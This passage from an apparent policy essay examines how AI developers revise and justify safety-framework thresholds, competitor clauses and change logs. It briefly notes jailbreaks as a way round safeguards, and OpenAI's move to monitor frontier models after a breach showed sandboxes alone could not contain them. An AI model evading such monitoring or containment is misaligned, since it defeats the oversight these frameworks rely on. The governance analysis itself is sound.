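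In Anthropic's defence, the cyber entry had never triggered any safeguard, so removing it did not release the company from any definite commitment. But readers had learned from the entry that a decision was pending. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating, with reasons, that it no longer counted cyberattacks among catastrophic risks or that it would deal with them in another document.

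#### Smaller changes in Anthropic's log

The log also shows that a useful reason can be short. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that a certain level of security had to stop. Anthropic explained that its concern about weapons was that many people would use an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. An outsider could object that one thief could publish the model for everyone. In the entry for version 3.3, by contrast, Anthropic explains the revised threshold for novel weapons only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that whether the threshold rose or fell, though Anthropic's August risk report has a short section on the change.

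In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed two of its testing rules and disclosed its own lapses in following them. It lengthened the interval between comprehensive rounds of tests from three months to six, and reported that its latest round had been three days late. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer, a safety margin to keep tests ahead of growth in effective computing power. It acknowledged that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer, and argued that the science could not yet support such a precise figure. Anthropic appears to have loosened rules it had failed to keep, though the changes may also be sensible, since hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities. Readers can weigh both explanations because Anthropic published its lapses together with its reasons.

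Calling a change a "clarification" needs some care, because the change can still move the threshold for some readers. In version 3.0, Anthropic described its AI research threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the overall rate of progress, and said this made the definition clearer without significantly changing its substance. But doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling productivity, so the threshold rose for anyone who had understood it as productivity. Anthropic has since removed the dates as well, without explaining why in either of its two log entries on this threshold.

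### When competitors have weaker safeguards

A developer can also weaken its response to a threshold without changing the threshold's wording, if its framework allows it to take competitors into account. OpenAI's April 2025 clause allows this under the conditions described earlier, and only after the company has confirmed that the risk landscape has changed. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) presented the clause as a sign of commercial pressure to release models quickly. Fortune (2025) compared it with OpenAI's earlier rule, which barred the release of any model above "medium" risk. Under the new rule, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind reserves a comparable right for its security levels.

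The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves less when rivals have weaker ones. Suppose a rival's model answers 10% of harmful requests and the developer's own answers 1%. People with harmful aims can use the rival's model, so the stricter safeguard stops few of them, but it still inconveniences honest users whose requests the model wrongly refuses. A developer that loses customers this way also has less money for safety research and less influence over the rules.

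A developer can also weaken its safeguards a great deal while remaining more protective than its weakest competitor. Suppose it relaxes them until its model answers 8% of harmful requests, up from 1% but still below the rival's 10%. Another company then releases a model that answers 20%, and the developer moves to 18%. Its safeguards now let through 18 times as many harmful requests as at the start. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise would prevent this only if the company measured every adjustment from the original 1% rather than from its latest level. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". Anterola and colleagues see similar pressure when one company adopts a weaker trigger, or one that outsiders can't verify.

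The claim that the rival's model makes the safeguard pointless can also be wrong, because some attackers will use whichever product they already have. The rival may repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, so a clause should state whether the developer will then restore its own protection.

Companies may also lack the information these clauses require. OpenAI has complained that it doesn't know other laboratories' standards. It could still judge a rival's public safeguards by testing a released model, but it would know much less about the rival's security or internal monitoring.

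Anthropic's current policy asks for more explanation than OpenAI's clause does. If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little, its Risk Report must cover four further subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- the benefits of continuing;
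- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Readers would therefore see figures, or at least judgments, for both the absolute and the added risk.

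Competitor clauses can also raise standards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

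None of these promises covers the case that motivated the rewrite, where competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that case. It also expects that it often won't have enough information to know which case applies.

A common threshold for all companies would remove much of the need for such clauses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed one in November 2026. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before any model crossed an agreed limit, so the more careful ones would not fall behind. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other tests.

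OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. The proposal allows the limits to move as confidence in safety techniques grows, and it doesn't settle who would enforce them. Whoever moved a shared limit would owe an explanation to the public and to every company that relied on it.

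### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have issued the rewritten rules that the press reported in August 2026. On 18 August, it announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect the abilities of future models. It cited the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, treated the rewrite as already in progress.

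Since then OpenAI has published its new practices in separate posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify this. On 10 November, the recent entries in OpenAI's *Safety* news list included a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public.

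OpenAI has given a fairly specific reason for one change in practice. It had relied heavily on sandboxes to contain its models, but the Hugging Face breach showed that a sandbox alone was not enough, so the company now monitors frontier models across most settings. Outsiders can see how the evidence led to the new rule.

The new monitoring rule also created something like a threshold outside the framework. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher" (GPT-5.6 Sol). OpenAI didn't explain why it drew the line at Sol rather than at an earlier model, or which tests show that a new model has reached Sol's level. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, so cost may have influenced the choice.

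When OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework, the law may not require it to explain the changes. SB 53 requires a public justification for material changes, but the document OpenAI designates for that law is its Frontier Governance Framework. There, OpenAI promises to log material updates to the Governance Framework, with justifications, within 30 days, and to present them to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It makes no such promise there about the Preparedness Framework. However, the Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyber almost word for word as "Tier 3". If OpenAI changed this threshold in only one document, the two would conflict, and it would have to explain the change when it brought the other into line. It would be simpler to publish one explanation for both.

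When OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in 2025, it explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria and said it would handle the problem by limiting political campaigning and monitoring use. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unpersuasive and argued that a danger that partly needs a response from society still needs one from the company. When cyber disappeared from Anthropic's policy, the policy contained no comparable argument for critics to answer.

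### What a change log should hold

A change log entry needs six parts: the old wording, the new wording, the reason, the evidence, the people consulted, and the effect on models already assessed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes several of these parts, though it covers the company's safety goals and not its thresholds. It preserves each former goal in its original words, with the date the company set it, its status and an explanation. For a goal about finding weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards, the page gives the February 2026 text, the target date of 1 January 2027, the completion date of 6 October, and the comparison the company used to judge the goal complete. The same layout would work for a threshold.

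An entry for the invented developer might read as follows, supposing that it moved its threshold because of new evidence:

| Part of the entry | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Old wording | "A model that helps a gang break into a small business while a person directs each step" |
| New wording | "A model that carries out the whole break-in without help" |
| Reason | Gangs that direct a model step by step succeed less often than we assumed. Our tolerance is still $20 million a year, and we still use high estimates. |
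| Evidence | A study by insurers found that new login checks stop many of these break-ins. Our high estimate of success fell from 3% to 2.8%, which puts the added harm at $19.2 million. At about 2.86% it would exceed our tolerance again. |
| People consulted | The same eight advisers as before. Two objected because the study covers only one country. |
| Effect on models already assessed | One model on sale was above the old threshold and is below the new one. We will keep its extra safeguards for six months while we check the estimate against new figures. |

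The entry covers what did not change as well as what did. Without the sentence about the tolerance and the high estimates, a reader could not rule out the other two explanations for the move. The 2.86% figure also shows that a small change would be enough to reverse the decision, which is presumably why the developer is keeping the safeguards for now.

Each log entry should include the old wording, since a link to an earlier document may stop working and few readers will compare two long policies line by line. When a developer deletes a threshold, the entry should give the new wording as "none" and name the document, if any, that now covers the danger. A developer should also log changes that leave the wording alone but alter how the threshold works in practice, such as a new evaluation cut-off, a different baseline, a clarification that settles a disputed meaning, or the use of a competitor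 clause.

When companies explain a threshold change, they are most likely to leave out its effect on existing models, which can be the most revealing part. xAI's final framework omitted cyber thresholds from its draft that Grok 4 had already exceeded. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not met its threshold for automating entry-level research, and that threshold appears to have been removed two weeks later. In either case, listing which models would have met the old threshold and which meet the new one would have shown readers whether the change affected a product already in use. A developer that finds no model affected should say so, because this is good evidence that no release depended on the change.
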